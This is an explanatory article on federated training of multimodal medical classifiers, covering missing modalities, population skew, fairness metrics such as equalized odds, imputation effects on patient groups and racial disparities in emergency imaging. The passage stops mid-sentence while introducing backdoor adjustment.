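# Fairness and robustness in federated medical classifiers when hospitals hold different data types and serve different populations

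## How hospitals train a shared diagnostic model, and how they differ

Federated learning lets several institutions train one model together while each keeps its own patient records. They exchange only the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In medicine the model is often a classifier, which estimates from a patient's data whether that patient has a disease or will soon get worse. Federated learning is attractive because it provides a larger sample. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) explains that there are usually plenty of patients, but their records are scattered across many health systems that cannot easily pool them. It also lists "unexpected imbalances in model accuracy" among the drawbacks of federated learning.

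Two differences between hospitals can produce such imbalances. Hospitals hold different types of data, or modalities. One might have chest X-rays, another electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and a third little beyond laboratory values. They also treat different populations. Researchers have mostly studied these differences separately, even though both can disadvantage the same patient. Some study what happens when a modality is missing, and others study whether a model serves each race, sex and age group equally well.

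Take four hospitals that want one model to detect heart failure. The figures are invented.

| Hospital | Records | X-ray | Radiology report | ECG | Health record | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | yes | yes | no | no | mostly White, middle-aged |
| 2 | 6,000 | yes | yes | no | no | younger, many Asian patients |
| 3 | 4,000 | yes | no | no | no | mostly Black, middle-aged |
| 4 | 2,000 | no | no | yes | yes | mostly White, over 70 |

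In *Examining Modality Incongruity in Multimodal Federated Learning*, Saha, Mishra and colleagues (2024) tested federations in which some hospitals have X-rays and reports and others have only X-rays. They limited each federation to four clients (participating institutions), partly because they consider that a realistic number for healthcare.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard training method is federated averaging, or FedAvg. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, devised it at Google for mobile phones, and hospitals inherited it. One round goes like this:

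1. The server sends every hospital the same current model, with parameters $w_t$.
2. Each hospital trains that model on its own records. It takes a small batch of patients, works out how the prediction error would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the error. It passes through its records a fixed number of times.
3. Hospital $k$ sends its altered parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$, back to the server.
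4. The server averages what it receives, weighting each hospital by its number of records $n_k$ out of the total $N$:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

In the example, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Then the next round begins. When the clients are phones, there are so many that the server picks a random fraction of them each round, but hospitals can often all take part in every round. The records never move, but that doesn't fully guarantee privacy. *FedCoRe* (Roth, Xu and Cnudde, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, warns that model updates can leak information unless the federation adds protections such as secure aggregation or differential privacy.

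The procedure is an attempt to minimise one quantity:

$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} F_k(w), \qquad F_k(w) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \ell_{k,i}(w)$$

Here $\ell_{k,i}$ is the loss on patient $i$ at hospital $k$, which grows as the prediction gets worse, and $F_k$ is the hospital's average loss. The $n_k$ cancels, so the objective is the average loss over all 20,000 records, as if they were in one database. Every record has equal weight, so each hospital's weight is proportional to its number of records. A fall of 0.1 in the average loss at Hospital 2 exactly offsets a rise of 0.3 at Hospital 4. The objective has no term for race, age, or which tests a patient has had, so a model can achieve a low overall loss and still perform badly for the old patients at Hospital 4.

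Why should averaging parameters work at all? If each hospital takes a single step on all of its data, the weighted average of the results is identical to one step on the pooled data. With many local steps that identity breaks, and what remains is an empirical finding. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks on separate samples of 600 handwritten digits. When the networks began from different random parameters, the average of the two was bad. When they began from the same parameters, which is what step 1 ensures, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Both samples came at random from one source, though, and hospitals are not random samples of one population. When clients' data differ in kind, which the literature calls the non-IID setting, the loss at one hospital can be an arbitrarily poor guide to the loss overall. (Averaging can also carry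 one hospital's bias to the others, and there is direct evidence of that.)

### Inside a multimodal classifier

A model that accepts X-rays, text and ECGs usually has three parts. An encoder for each modality $m$ turns the raw input $x_m$ into a list of numbers, $h_m = E_m(x_m)$, that summarises it. A fusion step combines the summaries of whichever modalities are present. A prediction head turns the combined summary into a score for each diagnosis.

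The encoders can be quite unlike one another. In one of the test beds that Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *Med-MMFL*, assembled, a 50-layer image network reads the X-rays, an 18-layer network of the same family reads the ECGs, and a small three-layer network reads the blood results. (The task there was to find the X-ray that belongs with a given ECG and set of blood tests, but a classifier can use the same encoders.)

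Methods differ more in fusion, the way they combine modalities. In *Hybrid Federated Learning for Multimodal Fusion under Missing Modalities and Site Heterogeneity*, Wu, Liang and Shi (2026) compute a score for each modality and add the scores, so in the basic form of their method a missing modality contributes zero. Saha and colleagues join the image features and the words of the report into one sequence and feed it to a single transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Where a hospital has no reports, they fill the text positions with padding, which carries no content.

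Under plain FedAvg, the server uses the same hospital weights to average every one of these parts. Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 have no ECGs, so they return the ECG encoder unchanged, and the average moves it only a tenth of the way towards what Hospital 4 has learned. *Multimodal Federated Learning under Dual-Axis Modality Missingness* (Orzikulova, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by averaging each encoder only over the clients that have its modality, weighted by how many of their records contain it. Hospital 4 alone would then set the ECG encoder, so the shared model would learn to read ECGs from only 2,000 patients, nearly all of them old and most of them White. Hospital 4 has no modality in common with the other three, so it can share only the fusion step and the prediction head with them.

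### Two ways for a modality to be missing

Orzikulova and colleagues write availability as two sets of zeros and ones, which they call masks. The client mask $c_{k,m}$ is 1 if hospital $k$ has modality $m$ at all. The record mask $a_{k,i,m}$ is 1 if patient $i$ at hospital $k$ has it. A patient can have only what the hospital has:

$$a_{k,i,m} \le c_{k,m}$$

The inequality allows a patient to lack a modality that the hospital holds, but not the reverse, so their masks can differ. The masks here list X-ray, report, ECG and health record, in that order. At Hospital 3, the hospital's mask and every patient's record mask are (1, 0, 0, 0). A patient at Hospital 1 whose X-ray never received a written report also has the record mask (1, 0, 0, 0), but that hospital's mask is (1, 1, 0, 0). The classifier receives only an X-ray for each of these patients.

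Making up for a missing report is a different problem at Hospital 1 than at Hospital 3. Hospital 1 has thousands of other patients with both an X-ray and a report, and can learn from them what a report tends to add. Hospital 3 has no such patients and must get that information from elsewhere. Roth and colleagues build their method around the fact that a model can learn what a modality contributes only from records that contain it and at least one other modality.

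Client-level missingness tends to reflect a hospital's equipment, infrastructure or protocols. Record-level missingness can come from a failed recording, a test that cost too much, or a decision not to examine a particular patient. In that last case, the missing data may itself carry information about the patient.

Studies seldom observe both kinds of missingness in naturally occurring data. For their experiment on Alzheimer's disease, Orzikulova and colleagues used records that were already incomplete across four modalities (brain MRI, genomic profiles, clinical assessments and biospecimen measurements), but they created the differences between clients by deleting modalities. Roth and colleagues imposed both kinds on four simulated clients.

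Wu and colleagues also describe a case that is easy to confuse with missing data, in which two institutions hold different modalities for the same person. For example, a clinic might have the ECG and an imaging centre the scan. No data are missing, but the records must be linked by a common identifier. The four-hospital example doesn't have this problem because no patient appears twice.

### Different patients and different machines

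Population skew means that hospitals differ in who their patients are or in how common each disease is among them. It is separate from the masks and can occur even when every hospital has the same tests. In *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms*, a study of delirium prediction, eleven Austrian hospitals all supplied the same variables, but one was a large university clinic and another specialised in geriatrics.

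Demographic skew and prevalence skew often occur together, since an older population has more heart failure, but they can harm a model in different ways. An older patient population requires the model to recognise the disease in patients who are less common in its training data, while higher prevalence means that the same X-ray finding should indicate a higher probability of disease. Equipment usually varies along with both. Wu and colleagues list acquisition protocols, patient mix and prevalence among the differences between hospitals, and the scanner model or radiation dose can alter an image even when the patient is unchanged.

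Most experiments create the skew artificially. A common approach is to split one dataset among clients. For each disease, each client's share of the cases is drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. A single parameter sets how uneven the shares are. Saha and colleagues used 100 for nearly equal shares, then 0.5 and 0.1 for increasingly uneven ones. This produces prevalence skew, but the draw doesn't take race or age into account, so a method that performs well on such a split has not been shown to handle demographic differences.

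In *FairFedMed*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) did nearly the reverse. They took 10,000 chest X-rays from each of two public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and treated each collection as a hospital. They sampled so that 40.5% of patients had disease at each site, but the demographics still differed. CheXpert had more White and younger patients, while MIMIC-CXR had more Asian and female patients. Imaging practice also differs between the two sources, so demographics alone may not explain a gap between the sites. Both sites hold X-rays, so the experiment does not test missing modalities.

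Some federations connect actual hospitals, but they are still the exception. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* describes one that runs behind hospital firewalls across Germany, and cites an earlier one that trained on MRI data across ten hospitals. Of the 68 studies in the review *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, 34 split a dataset artificially, 32 simulated a federation based on real sites, and only 6 ran on distributed hospital systems (a few studies count in more than one category).

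### Measuring accuracy and fairness

$Y=1$ means that a patient has the disease, and $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the model flags the patient. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model flags, $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1)$. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags, $\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0)$. The model produces a score $R$ and flags patients whose score reaches a chosen threshold, so both rates depend on that threshold.

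AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, $\Pr(R_{\text{sick}} > R_{\text{healthy}})$, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Two groups can have the same AUROC but very different sensitivities if they share a threshold and one group's scores are lower.

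For fairness between groups, let $A$ mark the group, 0 or 1. The demographic parity gap compares how often the model flags each group, whatever their health. *AFed* (2025), a method for fair federated training, uses it in this form:

$$\Delta_{DP} = \left|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)\right|$$

The equalized odds gap compares like with like, sick patients with sick patients and healthy with healthy. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equalized odds as the condition that both differences are zero. A common way to turn the condition into a single number is to take the larger difference:

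$$\Delta_{EO} = \max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y)\right|$$

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose there are 1,000 patients in each group, with 200 sick in group 0 and 100 sick in group 1:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
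| All patients flagged | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |

The demographic parity gap is zero, but the equalized odds gap is 20 percentage points, and group 1 has higher rates of both missed disease and false alarms. A perfect classifier would flag 20% of group 0 and 10% of group 1, which is a parity gap of 10 points with no errors. Hardt and colleagues raised both objections to demographic parity with loans in mind, and both apply more strongly to diagnosis, where the true rate of disease often differs by age, sex or race. Medical papers still report the parity gap. Li and colleagues report it, and they equalised prevalence between their two sites, but that does not by itself equalise prevalence between the races within a site.

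Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which applies only when $Y=1$. In diagnosis, this means equal sensitivity across groups. Li and colleagues abbreviate the equal opportunity difference as EOD, which readers could easily mistake for the equalized odds difference. A paper that reports only the equal opportunity difference leaves out false alarms. Composite scores, which combine accuracy and group gaps into one number, have other problems.

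### Fair to hospitals or fair to patients

In a federation, "fairness" can mean client fairness, where the model performs about equally well at each hospital, or group fairness, where it performs about equally well for each patient group. The names vary from paper to paper. Li and colleagues call client fairness "site fairness". The survey *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) calls it "performance distribution fairness" and uses "client-level fairness" for whether every client gets to take part in training. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists another version, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, in which the goal is to improve the model for the worst-off client or group of clients.

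With several hospitals, group fairness can be global or local. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the example of a city with one clinic in each neighbourhood. Global fairness requires equalized odds over all the city's patients together. Local fairness requires equalized odds within each clinic, which means adding the condition $C=c$, for clinic $c$, to both probabilities in the formula.

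A shared model can be equally sensitive for two groups within every hospital but not across all hospitals combined. Suppose it detects 90% of sick patients at Hospital 1, which has X-rays and reports, and 60% at Hospital 3, which has only X-rays. Within each hospital, it does equally well for Black and White patients. Of the sick patients at these two hospitals, 80% of White patients attend Hospital 1 and 80% of Black patients attend Hospital 3. Overall sensitivity is then $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 60 = 84\%$ for White patients and $0.2 \times 90 + 0.8 \times 60 = 66\%$ for Black patients. Neither hospital would find this 18-point gap by auditing its own records. The gap arises because the model is less sensitive at Hospital 3, where reports are missing, and most of the sick Black patients go there.

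### What robustness means

The term "robustness" is used even more loosely. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found eight meanings across 274 publications, from resistance to noisy labels to resistance to deliberate attack. Two of these matter for federated classifiers that use several modalities. From here on, a robust model is one that keeps its performance both when a patient lacks some modalities and when it is used at a hospital that took no part in training.

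The cleanest way to measure the effect of a missing data type is to withhold it from a trained model and see how much performance drops. Roth and colleagues withheld ECGs from a model that uses health records, X-rays and ECGs to predict which hospital patients will deteriorate within 48 hours. On the same patients, its AUROC fell from 0.6627 with the ECG to 0.5781 without it. The model was only moderately good at ranking patients even with the ECG, and without it the model kept about half of its advantage over chance (0.5). Only 42 patients in the test set deteriorated, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Roth and colleagues also did not break the drop down by race, sex or age, so it could be much larger in one group than the average.

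Such evidence is scarce. Balendran and colleagues mention one publication in their review that considered the absence of an entire modality. Tests at new hospitals are more common, but only 12 of the 68 cancer imaging studies had external validation. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* reviewed 22 studies, of which 6 reported validation at a held-out site or on external data. None explicitly reported a formal analysis of fairness or of patient subgroups.

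## Why some patient groups lack tests, and what that does to their diagnoses

Test results are usually missing because the patient could not get the test, a guideline did not call for it, or a clinician thought it unnecessary. Any of these can happen more often to patients of one race, sex, age or income than to others. A classifier then has less data on those patients and may miss more of their disease, even if it uses the data it has well.

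### Random and non-random gaps

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is present. For an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart), let $O=1$ if a patient's record contains one and $O=0$ if it doesn't. Let $X_{\text{obs}}$ be everything else in the record and $X_{\text{mis}}$ be what the scan shows or would have shown.

The scan is missing completely at random if its presence depends on nothing about the patient:

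$$\Pr(O=1 \mid X_{\text{obs}}, X_{\text{mis}}) = \Pr(O=1)$$

For example, a scanner breaks down and everyone with an appointment that day goes without.

The scan is missing at random if its presence depends only on what the record contains:

$$\Pr(O=1 \mid X_{\text{obs}}, X_{\text{mis}}) = \Pr(O=1 \mid X_{\text{obs}})$$

Statisticians call scan results "missing at random" when two patients with the same record are equally likely to have the scan, whatever it would show. For example, a clinic might scan every patient over 70 who has a high reading on a blood test for heart strain. The name is confusing because the clinic's choice of whom to scan isn't random in the everyday sense.

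If neither equation holds, the scan is missing not at random, meaning that its presence depends on the result itself or on something nobody recorded. For example, a doctor might order a scan because a patient looks grey and breathless, but record neither sign. Among patients with otherwise identical records, those with a scan will then tend to have weaker hearts than those without.

Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues point out in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2023) that the usual methods for filling in missing values assume that data are missing completely at random or missing at random. No one can tell from the records alone whether data are missing at random or not at random, because checking would require the missing values.

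An analyst can at least rule out that data are missing "completely at random" by checking whether their availability is associated with outcomes. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2025) reports such a check for 20,000 adults in MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from one US academic hospital. All had structured health records, about 65% had a discharge summary, 64% had a radiology report, and only 7% had a usable chest X-ray. Of the patients with all four types of data, 20.7% returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of the rest. For later admission to intensive care, the figures were 7.1% and 3.2%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that part of this may come from how the database's curators linked its parts, but sicker patients also tend to get more tests.

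A model can therefore use the presence or absence of a modality to make predictions. When Liang and colleagues had their model account for which modalities each patient had, its AUROC for readmission rose from 0.706 to 0.735. The model had partly learned the ordering habits of one hospital's doctors, so some of that gain could disappear at a hospital with different habits. Liang and colleagues compared patients by the set of modalities in their records, but not by race, sex or age.

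### How medical care leaves some records emptier

Jeanselme and colleagues describe three routes by which ordinary medical care produces less complete records for some groups.

One reason some patient groups lack tests is limited access to care. Insurance, education, mobility and distance from a hospital all affect how often people see a doctor and whether they can get advanced tests. People with poor access have fewer recorded check-ups and less complete medical histories.

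Guidelines can also leave a group out, because researchers often developed them on the population they thought was at highest risk. For instance, they studied cardiovascular disease mostly in men. Men with heart failure are more likely to report chest pain, while women may instead have fatigue. A rule that sends patients with chest pain for an echocardiogram will therefore miss a larger share of women with the disease, even though it never mentions sex. If, hypothetically, 70% of men and 40% of women with heart failure reported chest pain, those same percentages would get the scan. Jeanselme and colleagues call this "(mis)-informed collection".

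The last reason some groups lack tests is that doctors tend to order or record a test when they expect it to show something, which has been called confirmation bias. General practitioners, for example, are more likely to record a patient's weight if the patient is underweight or overweight. In some medical records, whether a doctor ordered a test is more closely related to the outcome than the test's result is. If doctors expect a disease less often in one group, members of that group who have it will get fewer tests.

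These routes correspond to different types of missing data. Limited access and guideline rules leave data missing at random if the record includes each patient's group and whatever else the rule depends on. When limited access is the only cause, data are missing completely at random within each group. Data are missing not at random when clinicians decide whether to test based on the result they expect.

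In a federation, limited access can also cause client-level missingness when the affected patients go to a hospital that lacks the equipment. Clinicians form expectations about individual patients, so those expectations cause record-level missingness.

### Filling in values can move errors between groups

Many models need a number in every field, so analysts fill in missing values before training, which is called imputation. The simplest method replaces each missing value with the average of the recorded ones. Jeanselme and colleagues proved that using each group's own average instead can give a disadvantaged group worse data, although analysts often do this and it seems fairer when groups differ.

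They measured the reconstruction error for group $g$, the average squared distance between the filled-in value and the true value. Three quantities determine it:

- $d_g$, how far the group's recorded average lies above the average of its missing values
- $\delta_g$, how far the group's recorded average lies above that of the whole population
- $v_g$, the variance of the group's missing values.

In this notation, the errors from using the group's average and the population's average are

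$$L_g^{\text{group}} = d_g^2 + v_g, \qquad L_g^{\text{pop}} = (d_g - \delta_g)^2 + v_g$$

If a group's recorded average is above the population's, it is a worse estimate for the group's untested patients than the population average whenever $d_g > \delta_g/2$. Suppose a blood test's recorded average is 60 in the group and 50 in the population. Doctors test only the group members who look ill, and the untested members would have averaged 48. The group average is then off by 12 for a typical untested patient, while the population average is off by only 2.

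The size of $d_g$ depends on how closely testing follows the result:

$$d_g = \frac{\rho_g\,\sigma_g}{\sqrt{\alpha_g(1-\alpha_g)}}$$

Here $\alpha_g$ is the share of the group that has the test, $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of the true values, and $\rho_g$ is the correlation within the group between having the test and the true value. If limited access is the only reason tests are missing, $\rho_g$ is zero and the group average is the better choice. When clinicians' expectations decide who gets tested, $\rho_g$ can be large, and nobody can estimate it from the recorded values. The recorded values alone therefore cannot show which method is better.

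Jeanselme and colleagues then tested whether this affects predictions. They simulated 101,000 patients, of whom 1,000 belonged to a marginalised group in which the disease presented differently. To imitate each route, they deleted half the values of one measurement in a subset of patients. They filled the gaps by several methods and trained a logistic regression to detect the disease. Over 100 repetitions, every method gave about the same AUROC for the whole population. For the marginalised group under limited access, however, the AUROC differed by more than 0.1 between filling the gaps with the population average and filling them with the group average.

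No method gave the smallest gap between groups for all three routes to missing tests. Filling in group averages worked best under limited access. Multiple imputation, which predicts each missing value several times from the patient's other values, worked best under guideline rules. When tests were missing because of clinicians' expectations, the best method was a version of multiple imputation that also used group membership and marked which values had been missing. Those markers made the marginalised group's results worse under limited access, plausibly because a missing value there reflects the patient's access to care and adds no information about their health.

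Real records gave similar results. Jeanselme and colleagues took 36,296 adults from MIMIC-III, an older database of intensive care patients, and used 67 laboratory tests from the first day to predict who would die in the following week. Patients who died had more test orders on average than survivors (7.57 against 5.68), and Black, female and publicly insured patients had fewer than others. They assumed a hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, and counted the patients at real risk whom the model left out.

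The model missed a smaller share of these patients among Black patients than among the rest when gaps were filled with population averages, but a larger share when they were filled with averages for each ethnic group. The overall AUROC was 0.745 with one method and 0.744 with the other, so a team that checked only overall performance would have had no reason to notice the reversal. Multiple imputation with group membership and markers gave the smallest AUROC gap by ethnicity but the largest by insurance.

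Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that developers should try several imputation methods and report the gaps between demographic groups under each. They tested fairness on pooled records with individual laboratory values missing, but did not test federated training or missing modalities. Estimating an entire scan or report from a patient's other data presents the same difficulty on a larger scale.

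### Who gets a scan in US emergency departments

The evidence on which patients go without tests is strongest for imaging. Much of it comes from the National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey, which samples emergency visits and weights them to represent the whole United States. In *The influence of patient race on the use of diagnostic imaging*, Ross, Kalia and colleagues (2020) used the survey to study emergency visits of every kind from 2006 to 2016. They found no sign that the racial gap in imaging changed over that period.

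Unachukwu, Adjei-Poku and colleagues (2025), in *Images in Black and White*, used the same survey to study patients aged 65 or over who came in with abdominal pain between 2013 and 2020. CT and ultrasound can quickly identify most of the serious, treatable causes, but no guideline settles who should have them. In 1,656 visits, 67.0% of White patients and 52.8% of Black patients had one or both. The comparison is unadjusted and includes only 234 visits by Black patients.

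*An analysis of disparities in imaging for suspected traumatic brain injury* (Avila Misciagno, Dancy and colleagues, 2025) selected survey visits from 2010 to 2021 for complaints that could indicate a brain injury, such as head wounds, falls, car accidents and headaches. The largest study, *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Emergency Department Diagnostic Imaging* (Marin, Rodean and colleagues, 2021), used billing data on 13 million visits to 44 US children's hospitals from 2016 to 2019.

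| Study | Visits | White patients imaged | Black patients imaged | Adjusted odds ratio, Black to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 325,037, all complaints | 49.3% | 41.3% | 0.78 |
| Unachukwu and colleagues | 1,656, age 65 or over, abdominal pain | 67.0% | 52.8% | not adjusted |
| Avila Misciagno and colleagues | 38,075, possible brain injury | not given by race | not given by race | 0.70 |
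| Marin and colleagues | 13,087,522, children | 33.5% | 24.1% | 0.82 |

The odds of imaging are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it. Applying the odds ratio of 0.82 for Black children to the White children's rate of 33.5% gives a rate of about 29%, which makes Black children about 13% less likely to have imaging, not 18%. This gap is smaller than the raw difference in the table because Marin and colleagues adjusted for age, diagnosis, insurance, chronic illness, hospital admission and other factors. Hispanic children also had less imaging, at 26.1% of visits, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.87.

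Marin and colleagues also adjusted for the hospital, so the remaining difference is mostly between children at the same hospital. In a federation, this difference would be record-level missingness, which would not show up in a list of the modalities each hospital holds.

In the brain injury study, the odds of imaging differed by sex, insurance and hospital location as well as race. They were lower for women than for men (odds ratio 0.89), for patients on Medicaid or children's public insurance than for the privately insured (0.84), and for rural than for urban hospitals (0.77). However, Avila Misciagno and colleagues had no measure of injury severity, and they counted imaging of any kind, not just head scans.

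A lower imaging rate can mean that doctors test one group too little, test the other too much, or see different problems in each group. Unachukwu and colleagues doubt that need explains their result. For need to explain it, White patients would have to have far more serious disease of the kind that CT detects, but older Black patients in emergency departments have higher rates of illness and death. Marin and colleagues think much of the imaging of White children is probably unnecessary.

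None of these four studies tested a classifier. They show that one modality is less often available for some groups, but the effect on diagnosis depends on which patients lack it. For example, if every untested patient were healthy, a model could not miss disease in them.

### Splitting a sensitivity gap into its parts

A group's sensitivity is an average over modality patterns. Let $M$ be a patient's pattern and $A$ the patient's group. Every sick patient has exactly one pattern, so the law of total probability gives

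$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=g) = \sum_m \Pr(M=m \mid Y=1, A=g)\;\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=g, M=m)$$

The first factor is how common the pattern is among the group's sick patients, and the second is the model's sensitivity for those patients.

The weights must come from sick patients only. In the records that Liang and colleagues studied, 6.5% of all patients had all four modalities, but the readmission rates imply that about 10% of readmitted patients did. The imaging rates from the emergency studies cover everyone who came in with a complaint, so they cannot go directly into this formula.

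Suppose there is one optional test. The model's sensitivity is 0.85 for patients who have it and 0.70 for those who don't, in both groups. Among the sick, 90% of group A have the test and 60% of group B do. Then

$$\text{A: } 0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.835$$
$$\text{B: } 0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.70 = 0.790$$

The model treats any two sick patients with the same tests equally well, whichever group they belong to, and still misses 4.5 more of every 100 sick patients in group B. Retraining the model to be equally sensitive within each pattern would change nothing, because it already is. (An evaluation restricted to patients with complete records would find 0.85 for both groups and no gap at all.)

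A missing test can make a model worse at detecting disease, and the size of the loss depends on the test. Bui, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Loud or Silent?*, trained a model on echocardiograms and ECGs to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. A value of 40% or less marks a common form of heart failure. On 245 held-out cases, the AUROC for detecting such values was 0.766 with both tests, 0.750 when they withheld the ECG, and 0.693 when they withheld the echocardiogram.

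These figures come from a single training run. Bui and colleagues have planned an audit by sex, age and race but have not yet run it. If women with heart failure get fewer echocardiograms, as Jeanselme and colleagues suggest, then they more often lack the test this model depends on most. Nobody has yet measured both the gap in testing and the model's dependence on echocardiograms in the same patients.

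Bui and colleagues also separate "loud" errors from "silent" ones. In a loud error, the model's estimate is close to the 40% cut-off, so a monitoring system could flag it for a doctor to review. In a silent error, the estimate is far from the cut-off and looks confident. In synthetic data, about 31% of the errors caused by dropping the echocardiogram were silent. Lower sensitivity in a group with fewer tests could therefore go unnoticed even at a hospital that reviews borderline cases.

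A model can also be less accurate for one group within a pattern. Let group B's sensitivity without the test fall from 0.70 to 0.62 and leave everything else as it was. Group B's overall sensitivity is now $0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.62 = 0.758$, and the gap is 7.7 points. It splits as follows:

$$\underbrace{(0.9-0.6)(0.85-0.70)}_{\text{availability: } 0.045} + \underbrace{0.4 \times (0.70-0.62)}_{\text{unequal accuracy: } 0.032} = 0.077$$

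The 3.2 points are what group B would gain if the model became as accurate for group B's untested patients as for group A's, with no change in who gets tested. Equal testing would gain group B more than the 4.5 points. If the hospital tested group B as often as group A and left the model alone, group B's sensitivity would rise to $0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.62 = 0.827$, closing 6.9 points of the 7.7-point gap. The gain is larger because testing also moves patients out of the untested category, where the model is least accurate for them.

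Even 6.9 points is a guess about the effect of more testing, because it is based on the assumption that the model would do as well on newly tested patients as on those who already get the test. If doctors now choose the obvious cases for testing, the newly tested patients will be harder to diagnose.

### Sensitivity by modality and race

*The Multimodal Paradox* (Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few papers to examine missing modalities and demographic fairness together. It uses pooled rather than federated records, from two emergency datasets derived from MIMIC. In one, the model predicts whether a patient will be admitted to hospital or sent home, and in the other, whether a patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. These outcomes are decisions about care rather than diagnoses, so if doctors admit one group too rarely, the labels contain that error, and comparing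 the model's predictions with them will not reveal it.

They began by training a separate model on each modality. These are some of the sensitivities by race:

| Only input | Predicted outcome | White | Non-White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | intensive care | 69.4% | 56.5% |
| ECG | intensive care | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| Triage data | hospital admission | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Vital signs | hospital admission | 64.0% | 63.0% |
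| Medication history | hospital admission | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Chest X-ray | hospital admission | 99.9% | 100.0% |

A model with a single input uses the same type of data for every patient, so differences in availability cannot contribute to these gaps. The gaps correspond to the unequal accuracy in the example. Sampath and colleagues describe the disparities as minimal, but among patients who went on to intensive care, the model using only vital signs missed 12.9 more per 100 non-White patients than per 100 White patients. They give no confidence intervals for these figures. The gap also depends on the outcome, and was only one percentage point when the same input was used to predict hospital admission.

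The X-ray result looks perfectly fair and is worthless. That model flagged nearly everyone, and its AUROC was 0.513, barely better than chance.

Sampath and colleagues then added modalities one at a time during training. Overall performance rose steadily in both datasets, but fairness did not consistently improve. For hospital admission, the difference in how often the model flagged White and non-White patients widened. Sensitivity fell at first and recovered once the model had diagnosis codes and arrival data. For intensive care, flagging rates and sensitivity both rose, which Sampath and colleagues count as a gain in fairness. It may not be one, because sensitivity can rise in every group while the gap between groups stays the same.

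*Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (2025), a second benchmark on MIMIC data, gives less cause for concern because adding modalities left demographic parity and equalized odds about the same. Performance still differed clearly by race and age, including worse prediction of death for Hispanic patients. Images contributed little to the predictions in the full dataset but much more among patients with no missing modalities. That may be one reason the fairness measures were stable, since an added modality can't change the group gaps much if most patients don't have it.

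Sampath and colleagues hid modalities from a trained model at random, choosing independently for each patient and each modality. Performance and their fairness measures both got worse, even with only one or two modalities hidden.

Random draws make data missing completely at random, so sick patients in every group lose each modality equally often. The availability part of the gap is then zero by design. In the invented example, if an experimenter gives the test to a random 75% of each group, sensitivity is 0.8125 for group A and 0.7925 for group B. That is a gap of 2.0 points, whereas the real gap is 7.7. The experiment correctly shows that the model is worse for group B's untested patients, but it does not reflect that group B has four times as many of them. Random masking is a fair test of equipment failure, but it can greatly understate the gap when access, guidelines or clinicians' expectations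 decide who gets tested.

### Missing tests as a source of false signals

A missing test can mislead a model as well as leave it with less information. Suppose that insurance affects both who gets a scan and who survives, and that doctors scan insured patients mainly when they are seriously ill. A model trained on these records may learn that patients without a scan tend to be less ill. It will then give a low risk score to a very sick uninsured patient who was never scanned.

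Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities*, describe this with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A hidden factor $Z$, such as demographics or hospital policy, affects the outcome $Y$. It also affects the patient's modality mask $M$, which determines the observed data $X_O$:

$$X_O \leftarrow M \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$$

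The observed data and the outcome are therefore correlated through $Z$, even where the data are irrelevant to the disease. $Z$ is a confounder, meaning a variable that affects two others, and Zhu and colleagues call the resulting error missingness bias.

The ideal remedy would be an experiment that observed every patient under every combination of modalities. Since no hospital could do that, they use backdoor adjustment, a standard technique in causal inference. It makes a prediction for each possible value of the confounder and then averages them. An ordinary model in effect computes

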